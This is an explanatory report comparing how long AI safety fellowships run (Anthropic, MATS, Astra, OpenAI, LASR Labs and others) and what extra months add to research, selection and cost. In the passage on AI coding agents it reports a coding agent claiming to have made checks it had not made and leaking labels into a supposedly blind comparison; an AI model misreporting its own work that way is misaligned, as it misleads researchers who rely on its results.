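# Fellowship length in AI safety programs: six months versus two months

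## The programs and how long they run

An AI safety fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement, usually full-time, in which someone new to the field works under an experienced researcher on making advanced AI systems less dangerous. Fellows are not regular employees. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told applicants to its first fellowship that they would work with its researchers for 40 hours a week without becoming its employees. The participants are called *fellows*, though MATS, one of the older programs, long called them "scholars". A *mentor* is the experienced researcher who proposes or approves the project and meets the fellow, usually once a week. *Research managers* are program staff who help fellows plan, stay on schedule and finish, while the mentor directs the research. The fellows who start a program together form a *cohort*.

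Most fellows come from outside AI safety. Anthropic designed its pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research, and it required no earlier work in the field. MATS accepts applicants of any background, and OpenAI (2026) invited social scientists and privacy specialists to apply alongside computer scientists. A typical fellow can therefore program or do mathematics well on the first day but may know little about which problems in AI safety are open or which would suit them.

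An organizer who mainly wants fellows to finish a piece of research, typically a paper, has reason to run long placements, while one who mainly wants to find out who is suited to which work has reason to run more, shorter ones. Research takes time because the fellow has to learn the background, settle on a question, run the experiments, throw out the ones that failed and write up the rest. But a fellow may discover that a whole research area bores them, or a mentor may discover that a promising applicant needs constant direction, and both would rather know this after eight weeks than after twenty-six.

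*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reviews a group of fellows who stayed on after the ten-week MATS program. It reports that fellows often called those ten weeks a "melting pot of ideas", in which they got to know the field and began a project. They spent the next four months finishing experiments and writing papers. Programs meant to provide both an introduction to the field and time to finish research are often divided this way, into a *main phase*, which every admitted fellow completes, and an *extension*, a further period of funded months for some of them. A few programs have also used a *sprint*, a research project of a few days to two weeks, for teaching, exploration or selection.

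### Anthropic: six months, then two plus four, then four

Anthropic announced its pilot in late 2024, for 10 to 15 fellows. They would choose projects and mentors in March 2025, start in the middle of that month and work for six months. The company's target was for every fellow to produce an AI safety paper by the end as first or co-first author, positions that normally go to whoever did most of the work. To support the plan, it cited about a dozen projects its researchers had completed with outside collaborators over the previous year, many of them published at leading venues. It did not explain why six months was the right length.

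Anthropic announced the next round, which had quite different terms, on 29 July 2025, according to Blockchain.News in *Anthropic AI Fellowship Program 2025* (2025). Copies of the job advertisement survive on job boards. In the British version, Anthropic offered about two months, with a possible extension of four more depending on "how well the collaboration is going", and asked for people who could work for at least two months and ideally six. It offered American applicants the same terms. Anthropic planned to match fellows to mentors and projects in the first week, in mid or late October, and to decide on extensions in mid-December, when fellows would have only roughly seven weeks of research to show. Those who continued would stay until mid or late April.

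The target had loosened as well. Anthropic now wanted each project to lead to a "public output", with a paper submission as an example.

Anthropic later dropped this divided design. In a posting with an application deadline of 12 January 2026, it offered four months to cohorts starting in May and July, mentioned a possible extension, and required applicants to be available for all four months. For the cohort starting in January 2027, Anthropic has kept the four-month length and the same looser aim of public outputs "like a paper".

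Anthropic gives no reason for either change in its announcements or advertisements. Built In, in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, linked the four-month cohorts to the program's success, but success would explain why a company runs more cohorts, not why each one is shorter. The most obvious possible reason is that Anthropic wanted to admit more people. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and a year has room for three four-month cohorts in a row but only two six-month ones. However, cohorts can overlap, as those of May and July 2026 did, so Anthropic could have expanded the program without shortening them.

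### MATS: a short main phase and a growing extension

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, began in late 2021 and operates in Berkeley and London. It is independent of the AI companies, though many of its mentors work at them. Each fellow joins a *stream*, a group that works under one or more mentors on a shared research agenda.

The first full-scale cohort, which had 31 fellows by MATS's count, spent eight weeks in Berkeley in summer 2022. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organizers planned for fellows to first do four weeks of part-time reading, then a two-week sprint with a mentor to test whether the two suited each other. For the following winter, they replaced the reading and sprint with six weeks of online training, again followed by eight weeks in person. *SERI MATS Program* describes an early form of the extension,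 which lasted two months. The extension had doubled to four months in *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*.

MATS went from eight weeks to ten in the winter of 2023–24, but most fellows still had eight weeks of research. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023* gives the dates as 8 January to 15 March, with the first two weeks set aside for most fellows' training, which had moved from their homes to Berkeley. (One stream kept a month of remote training, with a sprint in its second half.) The extension then ran for seventeen weeks, from 1 April to 26 July. Together, the program and extension made a little over six months of work, about the same as Anthropic's pilot. MATS offered this combination again in *Apply to MATS 7.0*, for the cohort that began in January 2025. Anthropic adopted nearly the same design later that year, when it switched to two months plus four.

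MATS has since lengthened both parts. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for winter 2026, the main phase of that cohort ran for twelve weeks, from 5 January to 27 March, and the summer 2026 cohort also had twelve. The autumn 2026 cohort went back to ten, from 28 September to 4 December. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027 again list twelve, from 19 January to 10 April, and MATS has scheduled the summer 2027 cohort for another twelve weeks, from 1 June to 20 August.

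The shorter length in autumn 2026 probably has more to do with the calendar than with any view about research. This was MATS's first autumn cohort, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes it as part of a move to three cohorts a year but doesn't explain its length. A twelve-week program starting on the same date would have ended on 18 December, a week before Christmas.

The extension has grown much more than the main phase. During 2025 MATS began to offer extensions of six to twelve months, although its page for the winter 2026 cohort still listed four to six. MATS accepts most fellows who apply for the extension. The default is now six months of funding, after which a fellow can apply for six more. A fellow who takes the extension spends about eight to fifteen months in the program altogether, so MATS, the standard example of a short fellowship, offers the longest stay of the four programs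 described here.

Immigration rules may have helped to keep the main phase of MATS short. MATS used to advise many foreign fellows to enter the United States under the visa waiver program, which allows a stay of up to 90 days. That is long enough for a ten- or twelve-week phase but not a six-month one. The 2024 retrospective lists Britain's longer visas, which allowed fellows up to six months of independent research, among the attractions of spending the extension in London. But visitors with a B-1 visa could already stay in the United States for up to 180 days, and MATS now arranges J-1 exchange visas. Its organizers have not named visas as a reason for the main phase's length.

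MATS's requirements fit a program of ten or twelve weeks. Midway through, fellows submit a research plan that sets out the danger they want to address, how their work would reduce it and what they will produce. At the end they present their research at a symposium. A paper is welcome, but MATS told the winter 2026 cohort only that a project "may result in a paper submission or blog post". The organizers have described the program's main goal as helping participants develop as AI safety researchers.

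### Astra and OpenAI

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Astra began as a three-month project with an experienced adviser, according to Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*. *Astra Fellowship* gives the advertised length for the January 2026 cohort as three to six months. The timetable in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* shows a main program from 5 January to 31 March and an extension to the end of June. Constellation then replaced the two parts with a single five-month block, from September 2026 to February 2027. It wants Astra to advance research and to move people into full-time safety jobs or help them start new projects, and it does not set a paper as the shared goal for fellows.

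OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot program, in April 2026. It runs for twenty-one working weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to finish with a substantial research output, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or a dataset.

Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, gives exactly the same dates for Astra. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Constellation helps run OpenAI's fellowship and provides its fellows with desks in Berkeley. It also handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's program and runs the Berkeley workspace where Anthropic's fellows work. All three programs last four or five months, but because Constellation is involved in each, this is weaker evidence for that length than three separate decisions would be.

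| Program | Cohort | First block | Extension | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | 6 months | None announced | A (co-)first-authored paper by every fellow |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 2 months | 4 months | A public output, such as a paper submission |
| Anthropic | May 2026 to January 2027 | 4 months | Possible for the 2026 cohorts | A public output, such as a paper |
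| MATS | Summer 2022 to summer 2023 | 8 weeks, after online training | 2 months, later 4 | Developing fellows as researchers |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 to summer 2025 | 10 weeks | 4 months, later 6 to 12 | Same |
| MATS | Winter and summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 4 to 6 months, later 6 to 12 | Same |
| MATS | Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 6 to 12 months | Same |
| MATS | Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 6 or 12 months | Same |
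| Astra | January 2026 | 3 months | Up to 3 months | Research, and moving fellows into safety work |
| Astra | September 2026 | 5 months | None announced | Same |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Just under 5 months | None announced | A substantial output: paper, benchmark or dataset |

### What the choice is now

In comparisons of these programs, "two months" means anything from 8 to 12 weeks. The range matters because 12 weeks is 50% longer than 8, and because some programs spend the first week or two on training or on matching fellows to projects. Fellowships that run for six months in a single block are now rare, and none of the four programs offers one.

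Applicants in late 2026 were more often choosing between two designs. Anthropic, Astra and OpenAI offer a single block of four to five months. MATS offers ten or twelve weeks and then, for most fellows, an extension of at least six months. Fellows in a single block know from the start how long they have and can pick a project to fit. At MATS, a fellow and mentor can stop after three months or continue for a year, but the fellow starts without knowing which will happen.

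The designs also overlap. MATS has a stream whose mentors all come from Anthropic, and its fellows frequently receive funding and mentorship after MATS to complete their projects, usually as a (co-)first-authored paper. A short program thus leads them to the result Anthropic wanted from its six-month pilot.

The programs' results are harder to compare than their lengths because the programs admit different people. A better record at one program may be a *selection effect*, a difference that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the program did. The problem arises even within Anthropic's program, which grew from a pilot of 10 to 15 people to more than 200 fellows in total while it shortened from six months to four.

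## What the extra months add to a research project

In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors at MATS, divides a research project into four stages. The researcher chooses a problem (*ideation*), learns enough about it to see what might be going on (*exploration*), gathers enough evidence to believe a few key hypotheses (*understanding*), and condenses the findings into a short, well-supported account that others can read (*distillation*). A ten-week fellow still has to get through the first two stages, which take up a much larger share of ten weeks than of twenty-six.

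### A project week by week

Choosing a project takes about a week of the ten-week MATS stream whose mentors all work at Anthropic. According to MATS's page *Anthropic*, the mentors first pitch projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then try projects out, mainly to see which ones are likely to fail, before they submit their preferences. They start on their assigned projects in the second week, each under the mentor who pitched it. From then on, MATS has the fellows meet their mentors weekly, and some project teams also meet daily on their own.

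The research plan is due around the midpoint, and fellows need a poster for the symposium in the final days (MATS, 2026). A fellow who settles on a plan at the end of week five has five weeks left for both the main experiments and the poster.

Boyd Kane, a fellow in the winter 2026 cohort, recalls in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) that his team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring before it settled. Most other teams, as far as he could tell, spent two weeks or less. The mentors reviewed the past week's experiments every Thursday, and Kane sometimes learned then that a full day had gone into something that could never have worked.

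Mentors give most of their feedback at meetings with fellows, so the length of a program limits how often they can correct a project. If meetings are weekly from the second week on, a fellow gets about 9 in a ten-week program, 16 in a seventeen-week program and 25 in a twenty-six-week program. If the first idea fails at the end of week five, the fellow has 5, 12 or 21 weeks left for the second one.

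Here is one plausible way to spread the same steps over the three lengths, with the ten-week column built around MATS's milestones:

| Step | 10 weeks | 17 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches, trials and matching | Week 1 | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| First experiments, changes of direction | Weeks 2–5 | Weeks 2–6 | Weeks 2–8 |
| Main experiments | Weeks 6–8 | Weeks 7–11 | Weeks 9–15 |
| Controls | Week 9, if at all | Weeks 12–14 | Weeks 16–20 |
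| Writing | Week 10 (a poster or rough draft) | Weeks 15–17 | Weeks 21–25 |
| Submission | After the program | Week 17 | Week 26 |
| Peer review | After the program | After the program | After the program |

The longer schedules leave much more time for *controls*, experiments that test whether a more ordinary cause explains the main result. A project by Anthropic's fellows on "subliminal learning" shows why these matter. As Anthropic describes it, a model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. A fellow could show this basic result with one pair of models. But a skeptic would ask whether the numbers contained hints about owls, so the researchers filtered the data rigorously, and the effect persisted. They also found that it appeared only when both models shared the same base model. A fellow who gets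 the main result in week eight of ten has to leave most checks of this kind for later.

Money can make up for some of the missing time. Kane began by running experiments overnight, then realized that 32 graphics processors could do in half an hour what two did in eight hours. Both use 16 processor-hours, but using 32 lets a fellow see the results and try something else the same day. The extra processors don't help a fellow who has yet to work out what to try or who is waiting for the mentor's opinion.

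### Deadlines and peer review

Fellows in this field mostly aim at three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each of which takes papers once a year. According to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, papers were due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September, 20 weeks later. ICML will take about 14 weeks to review papers due on 22 January 2027, and ICLR planned about 12 weeks for those due on 25 September 2026. To hear from ICLR before leaving a six-month program, a fellow would have to submit by about week 14. Even a long fellowship therefore gives fellows time to submit a paper, but rarely to have it accepted before they leave.

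The start date can matter as much as the length. MATS's autumn 2026 cohort began three days after ICLR's deadline, and its main phase ends seven weeks before ICML's deadline, so those fellows can aim for ICML only if they keep working into the winter. Kane's cohort finished in late March 2026, and Kane and a coauthor submitted their paper to NeurIPS during the extension. The OpenAI and Astra fellows started in mid-September and will reach ICML's deadline in week 19 of 21, which is close to ideal.

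A six-month fellowship can line up badly with conference deadlines. On the 2026 dates, one that started in mid-March, as Anthropic's pilot did in 2025, would have reached the NeurIPS deadline in its eighth week and ended about two weeks before the ICLR deadline.

Fellows can get a paper accepted faster at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the due date for workshop papers and required the organizers to answer within a month. Workshops usually accept shorter and less finished work, so a workshop paper is weaker evidence of a completed project than a main conference paper. Fellows can also post a paper online at any time without review.

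### What MATS fellows did with four more months

MATS has asked fellows what they gained from an extension. In spring 2024, 36 fellows took the four-month extension, and another 14 applied unsuccessfully. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a strong research plan and their own funding, generally from a grantmaker, so the 36 had projects that already looked promising. MATS's retrospective draws on a survey that 16 of them, mostly in London, answered near the end of the extension, and on a survey and interviews with 18 about five months later.

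Almost all the fellows said they wanted the extension because ten weeks was only enough to build momentum, and their results were still far from publishable. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work they could show to others. This is the most direct evidence that ten weeks is too short for a typical project, since it comes from people who had just tried to complete one in that time. But fellows who finished in ten weeks, or who decided that research wasn't for them, had less reason to apply for an extension, so they were less likely to be asked.

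About 75% of the fellows released their results in some form, such as a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also gives a figure of about 57% for peer-reviewed papers. Its summary describes this as a share of the fellows who released something, which would be about 43% of all fellows, but a later passage describes it as a share of "the total cohort". Either figure is high for people who were mostly new to the field, although MATS warns that those who responded may not represent the rest. MATS has no comparable figure for similar fellows who left after ten weeks, so the surveys can't show how many of the papers would have appeared without the extra months.

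The fellows were less uniformly pleased with their output than with the program. A third fell short of their original goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them. Mentors were less involved than before, and research managers made up for some of this. Some fellows felt isolated or had trouble staying motivated. In one case, new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research without having met them, and MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved several weeks. Some of the extra time is therefore wasted, and fellows with little supervision may waste more.

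The extension was also meant to help fellows find jobs, with mixed results. Five months later, 11 of the 18 respondents worked full-time on AI safety and four did some related work. The other three had no job or funding, which MATS called a partial failure of its own efforts to prepare fellows for life after the program. One fellow had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research, and several had started or returned to PhDs. Many had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do so and succeeded. One fellow did join such a company, in a technical job unrelated to safety.

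Five months was probably too soon to judge. Sara Price, a fellow quoted in the retrospective, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS. According to MATS, she now leads alignment training at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's publication rates

Judging by two figures Anthropic has published for its own fellowship, papers seem to have become rarer as the program got shorter. In advertising its four-month cohorts of May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By late 2026, it reported that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows had published work from their fellowship.

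The figures measure different things, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or publish software without writing a paper. The figures also cover different people. A later version of the advertisement, which survives in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes the 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts" without identifying it. If that was the pilot, which was planned for 10 to 15 people, a single fellow would change the figure by seven to ten percentage points.

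The 65% figure covers fellows from six-month, four-month and divided programs, and seems to include some who had barely finished. Anthropic published it while taking applications for January 2027, with a deadline of 18 October, and fellows who had started in July would not complete their four months until about November. Including such recent fellows could account for the whole difference. For example, if 130 of 200 fellows (65%) had published and 38 of the others had not yet had time to, the rate among the remaining 162 would be 80%.

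A selection effect may also play a part, since both the size and the makeup of the intake have changed. Built In lists five workstreams for the program, including machine learning systems and a track for economics, society and policy. To measure the effect of length, Anthropic would need to compare six-month and four-month fellows at the same interval after they started, using the same definition of a publication. It hasn't released figures by cohort.

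### Thirteen weeks at LASR Labs

Anthropic chose six months when it wanted a paper from every fellow. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs has the same goal, but its program lasts 13 weeks. In week 0, participants study and criticize a handful of proposed projects and name the ones they prefer. LASR then puts them into teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor, and the teams have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper.

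Groups at LASR Labs often get their papers accepted. LASR reports that four of its five groups got papers into NeurIPS workshops or ICLR in 2023, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers in 2024. The main conferences are harder to get into, but LASR told applicants for summer 2026 that NeurIPS had accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. LASR counts three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 and reports that the organizers chose one for a talk, which they do for only a small share of papers.

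A paper may take about as much work as one fellow can do in six months, but a team can finish it sooner. Three or four people working for 12 weeks put in 36 to 48 person-weeks, compared with 26 for one fellow working alone for half a year. One member of a team can run controls while another writes. The comparison understates the work put into projects in the longer programs a little, because their fellows don't always work alone. Kane had a teammate, and some of Anthropic's fellows have worked in pairs.

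LASR also saves its teams much of the search for a question by having projects ready in week 0. But a team can't work in parallel on steps that depend on each other, such as dropping one idea and learning enough to choose the next. If a project fails in week six, the team has lost half its time, however many people it has.

LASR published these results to attract applicants, and it doesn't report how much work the teams did after the 13 weeks to get their papers accepted. Given the conference deadlines, they must have done some. ICLR's 2026 deadline fell in the tenth week of LASR's summer cohort, early enough to force teams to cut their experiments short, and the winter 2027 cohort starts only 11 days before ICML's deadline. Still, a team that starts with a research question already prepared can evidently submit a good paper in about three months. The MATS fellows who felt far from publication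 after ten weeks had less time, and many had spent part of it choosing what to study.

### AI coding agents

AI agents that write and run code could make all of these schedules too generous. In their 2027 call for papers, ICLR's program chairs tell experienced researchers that they can now "perhaps" halve the time needed for the kind of project they would have submitted five years ago. The chairs ask for more ambitious projects and "slow science" rather than twice as many papers, and they warn newcomers that a typical ICLR paper takes more work than any current agent can do on its own.

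People who run fellowships and courses have offered less precise estimates. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reported that Nanda thought his MATS fellows were already going "way faster" with AI help. These fellows study the inner workings of models, and the commenter thought AI was especially useful for such projects. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advises people doing a 30-hour sprint to leave all the coding to agents so that they have more time to choose experiments and write.

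Kane's experience was more mixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote working programs very quickly but left bugs that were hard to spot and claimed to have made checks it hadn't. When Kane asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, the agent often put the name of the behavior in question in a file name that the supposedly blind reviewer could see. Kane once tried to run four serious experiments at the same time, found critical flaws in all of them and went back to two. BlueDot advises questioning the same model about its code until you are confident the code is right. Kane's account suggests that this isn't enough, and that some of the time fellows save on coding has to go into checking.

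Organizers do not acknowledge that any of this has made their programs shorter. MATS says in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* that it moved to three cohorts a year to expand capacity, and it has mostly lengthened its main phase since 2024. LASR now offers its teams guidance on automating their research, but still gives them 13 weeks, as it did in 2025.

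## Short phases as a way to explore and select

Ten weeks can be enough to show whether a fellow should spend longer on research, even though it is often too short to produce a paper. An application mostly describes earlier work, done for other people and on other problems. Over a few weeks of working together, a mentor can see how a fellow chooses a question, reacts to a failed experiment and takes criticism. The fellow also learns whether they still like research when debugging takes up most of a week.

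### What applications predict

MATS (2026) analyzed selection data from five cohorts while planning its autumn 2026 admissions. For three of them, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them during the program. The applications accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2025, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

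These results understate how useful applications are, because they cover only people MATS had already admitted. A test can't separate fellows who nearly all did well on it, and 40% of those admitted in winter 2023–24 had a perfect CodeSignal score. The mentors' ratings are also a crude measure, since mentors tended to rate a fellow high or low on everything.

Applications did better at predicting who would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, the statistical models in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* would pick the right one about three times in four. But MATS built and tested each model on the same fellows, between 21 and 87 per cohort, so the models would probably do worse on new applicants. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the strongest fifth is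 largely guesswork. A trial can add the most information when a mentor is choosing among those strong applicants.

### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda's MATS stream on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, uses such a trial. Applicants for winter 2026 spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. Nanda considered this a fairly realistic simulation of research. In *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 application*, an applicant for the following round writes that it would have been better to spend two hours on each of four projects and continue with the most promising.

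Nanda planned to take about 32 applicants into a paid, five-week online phase. They would prepare part-time for three weeks by reading papers, attending talks and doing projects together that lasted a few days, then spend two weeks on a full-time sprint in pairs. About eight, chosen largely for their work in the sprint, would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley working on papers in pairs. After that, they could extend for another 3 to 12 months.

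Nanda had run a similar selection for several years. In winter 2023–24, 30 people competed and 10 advanced. The pairs who advanced continued their sprint projects in Berkeley. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same two stages for summer 2026, again with about 32 places in the first and about eight in the second.

According to Nanda, almost all fellows in recent cohorts have published at least one conference paper as co-first author. This is a strong record, but anyone who passed both the research task and the sprint was already likely to do well, so the selection effect must be large. Nanda also reports that five of the eight fellows in summer 2025 had little prior experience with interpretability. A mentor relying on credentials might have rejected some of them.

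Nanda's process chooses different people from MATS's central screening, in which a language model scores written applications. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through that screening for summer 2026. Fourteen failed it, but eight of them still ended up on some stream's list of preferred applicants, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes most of those eight listings to Nanda's own process, so the result can't show which method was right, only that the central screening would have turned away people whom a mentor wanted after seeing their research.

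Most participants in the online phase don't advance, but some still benefit from it. In the summer 2025 round, five found other MATS mentors by taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. If that round also started with about 32 people, between a third and about 60% of those who didn't advance got a mentor or help with a paper, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Nanda says the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Jay Bailey, who took part in winter 2022–23 and didn't advance, said it helped settle whether to pursue interpretability long term.

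Nanda warns applicants that some people find it very stressful to know their chances in the competition, although participants generally cooperate, partly because they need partners. The phase also has little structure, with one mentor for more than 30 people, and people with full-time jobs may struggle to find time for it. A participant can therefore do badly for reasons that would matter much less in Berkeley, where they would have 12 weeks free for research and a weekly meeting with Nanda.

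### How much time the trial saves

If the three part-time weeks count as half-time, each participant in the online phase works the equivalent of 3.5 full-time weeks, and the whole sequence takes 32 × 3.5 + 8 × 12 = 208 person-weeks. Keeping all 32 people for 12 weeks would take 384 person-weeks, and keeping them all for 26 weeks would take 832. Even if all eight finalists stayed another 26 weeks, the sequence would take 416 person-weeks, half of the 832.

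But Nanda could not have kept all 32. Each pair gets an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week, so 16 pairs would need 24 hours. The more realistic alternative is to choose eight people directly from the research task, which would take only 96 person-weeks after admission. Compared with that, the online phase adds 112 person-weeks, or 14 per fellow admitted. It is worth running only if it finds clearly better fellows or if the other 24 people benefit enough from it.

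The research task also takes time. If 100 applicants each spend 12 to 20 hours on it, that is 30 to 50 full-time weeks in total, and most of them will not get in. Nanda has tried to make the task useful to them as well, and says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career.

### When the sprint misjudges someone

If Nanda admits the wrong person, that person takes one of about eight places for 12 weeks, and a partner has to share a project with them. Wrongly rejecting someone is harder to notice, because nobody sees what that person would have done in Berkeley. MATS has said it would rather risk turning down a strong applicant than admit a weak one, since mentors' time is its main constraint. That makes sense for the program, but a good researcher who judges their ability by one bad sprint may leave the field. Nanda lets people try again in the next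 cohort, which helps those who can wait.

Two weeks is also too short to show some of the abilities that matter most. Nanda uses the term "research taste" for the judgment to choose a good problem, know when to give up on it and recognize when the evidence is strong enough. People learn this slowly because it takes a long time to find out whether they were right. In a two-week sprint, someone may make only one or two such choices, so a lucky pick can look like good judgment.

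A mentor cannot tell from a two-week sprint whether someone will stay motivated in the fourth month, run tedious controls or finish a paper after the interesting part is over. Motivation became a problem for some fellows in the 2024 extension. Sprints also favor people who start fast and already know the tools, though three weeks of preparation partly reduces that advantage. A mentor can overlook someone who learns slowly but would be ahead by month six. And because participants work in pairs, a mentor may not be able to tell who had the ideas.

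### The MATS main phase as a gate

In most MATS streams, the toughest selection happens before the fellowship starts. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application). For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers.

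Far more people pass from the main phase to the extension. MATS tells prospective applicants that it accepted roughly 80% of fellows who applied for the extension in recent cohorts. Its advertising for the summer 2026 program said that about 75% of all main-phase fellows continue, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* puts that share at over 80%.

| Cohort or announcement | Share who got an extension | Out of |
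|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 cohort | 72% (36 of 50) | Fellows who applied for it |
| Winter 2023–24 cohort | 57% (36 of 63) | All fellows |
| "Recent cohorts" | About 80% | Fellows who applied for it |
| Summer 2026 announcement | About 75% | All fellows |
| Autumn 2026 announcement | Over 80% | All fellows |

If the two 80% figures describe the same cohorts, almost every fellow must have applied, but they may describe different ones. Either way, the share of all fellows who continue has risen since 2024, from 57% to over 80%.

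Funding probably explains much of this. In 2024, when fellows still had to find their own funding, 42 applied to one grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, and 30 succeeded. Five others already had grants. At least 35 fellows therefore had funding, and MATS accepted 36, so the funders may have decided most cases. MATS valued the funders' decisions as an outside opinion of the research. It now pays for the extension itself, so fellows no longer have to find funding, but MATS no longer gets that outside opinion.

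MATS also considered the grades that reviewers gave fellows' research plans, but these seem to be a poor guide. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between plan grades and mentors' ratings falls from 0.23 in winter 2025 to 0.06 in winter 2026 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The grades had almost no relation to whether fellows later published. Mentors presumably know more about fellows after working with them for ten weeks than reviewers do from reading a plan, so the mentor's endorsement is the most informative of the 2024 criteria.

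The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a ten-week fellowship, extends a smaller share of its placements than MATS does. CBAI reports that about half of its first cohort received funding for one to four more months. It doesn't report how many fellows wanted to stay, so its selection for extensions may not be any stricter than MATS's.

A selection step that 80% of fellows pass saves little time. Suppose 100 fellows complete 12 weeks and 80 of them continue for another 26. They use 3,280 person-weeks, 14% less than the 3,800 they would use if everyone continued. Nanda's sequence, by contrast, uses 75% less time than keeping all 32 participants for 26 weeks. MATS does most of its screening before the main phase begins, so the later selection step can remove only fellows who should not have been admitted.

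The gate is probably more useful as an easy stopping point. In a single five-month block, a fellow who has lost interest has to quit, and a mentor who wants to end the arrangement has to dismiss someone. At MATS, either of them can let the arrangement end with the main phase. A fellow who leaves then may have failed to get an extension, but may also have found a job or gone back to a PhD. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that nobody left the 2024 extension early. This may be because those likely to leave had already done so at the gate, or because people rarely leave a funded placement partway through, and a scheduled stopping point is useful in either case.

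### Trials for hiring and for newcomers

Some organizations run short programs mainly to find people to hire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026 on technical AI governance, such as how to verify an international agreement to halt AI development. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) named finding full-time hires as one of the fellowship's main goals. Fellows would choose or design a project in the first week and spend the other seven working on it with the team that might employ them.

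Seven weeks of real work is a thorough test of a potential hire. The format suits MIRI because the team wanted applicants who already had research or policy experience and could work alone for long stretches. MIRI's *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, published after the fellowship ran in summer 2026, adds that promising researchers have usually spent significant time learning the field before they join such a program. A complete newcomer might need most of the seven weeks to catch up. MIRI has no current plans for another round, and its post doesn't give the number of hires, so it is hard to tell how well the trial worked.

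Apart Research, a remote organization that trains AI safety researchers, starts with a much shorter trial, a weekend sprint that anyone can join without leaving a job. Apart invites the best teams into its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. It then selects some of them for a fellowship of four to six months. Apart describes dropping people after a sprint or the Studio as "a feature", because it can then concentrate its support on the most promising projects.

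By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports across 45 sprints. It also counted 105 fellows, who produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, and 30 placements at other organizations. That is about one fellow for every 50 sprint participants, but the ratio is only a rough guide to how selective the process is, since many people attend a weekend event out of curiosity and never intend to apply for more. Apart's later tally lists over 6,000 participants and 55 events but still 22 papers, which is expected because papers take months longer than sprints.

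Many newcomers can produce a report in a weekend. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a 2026 event where 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, though most had never done AI safety research. A report written in 48 hours is weak evidence of whether its author could finish a paper, but it can get them noticed. Apart says that Sami Jawhar got a job at METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, largely because of a sprint project.

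## Costs, mentor time and careers

A weekend sprint costs its organizer little per participant, but a full-time fellow costs thousands of dollars a week. Most of that goes on pay and *compute*, the rented processing power for experiments. Anthropic offered American fellows in its May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week and budgeted about $15,000 a month for each fellow's compute, a total of about $7,300 a week per fellow. At those rates, a fellow costs about $73,000 for ten weeks, $127,000 for four months and $190,000 for six months.

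MATS pays fellows less in cash but covers their housing, meals and travel during the main phase. For summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for the twelve weeks. It has since moved to monthly rates, which the table converts into totals.

| Placement | Stipend | Compute | Total | Also covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 rates, 10 weeks | $38,500 | $34,600 | $73,100 | |
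| Anthropic's 2026 rates, 4 months | $66,700 | $60,000 | $126,700 | |
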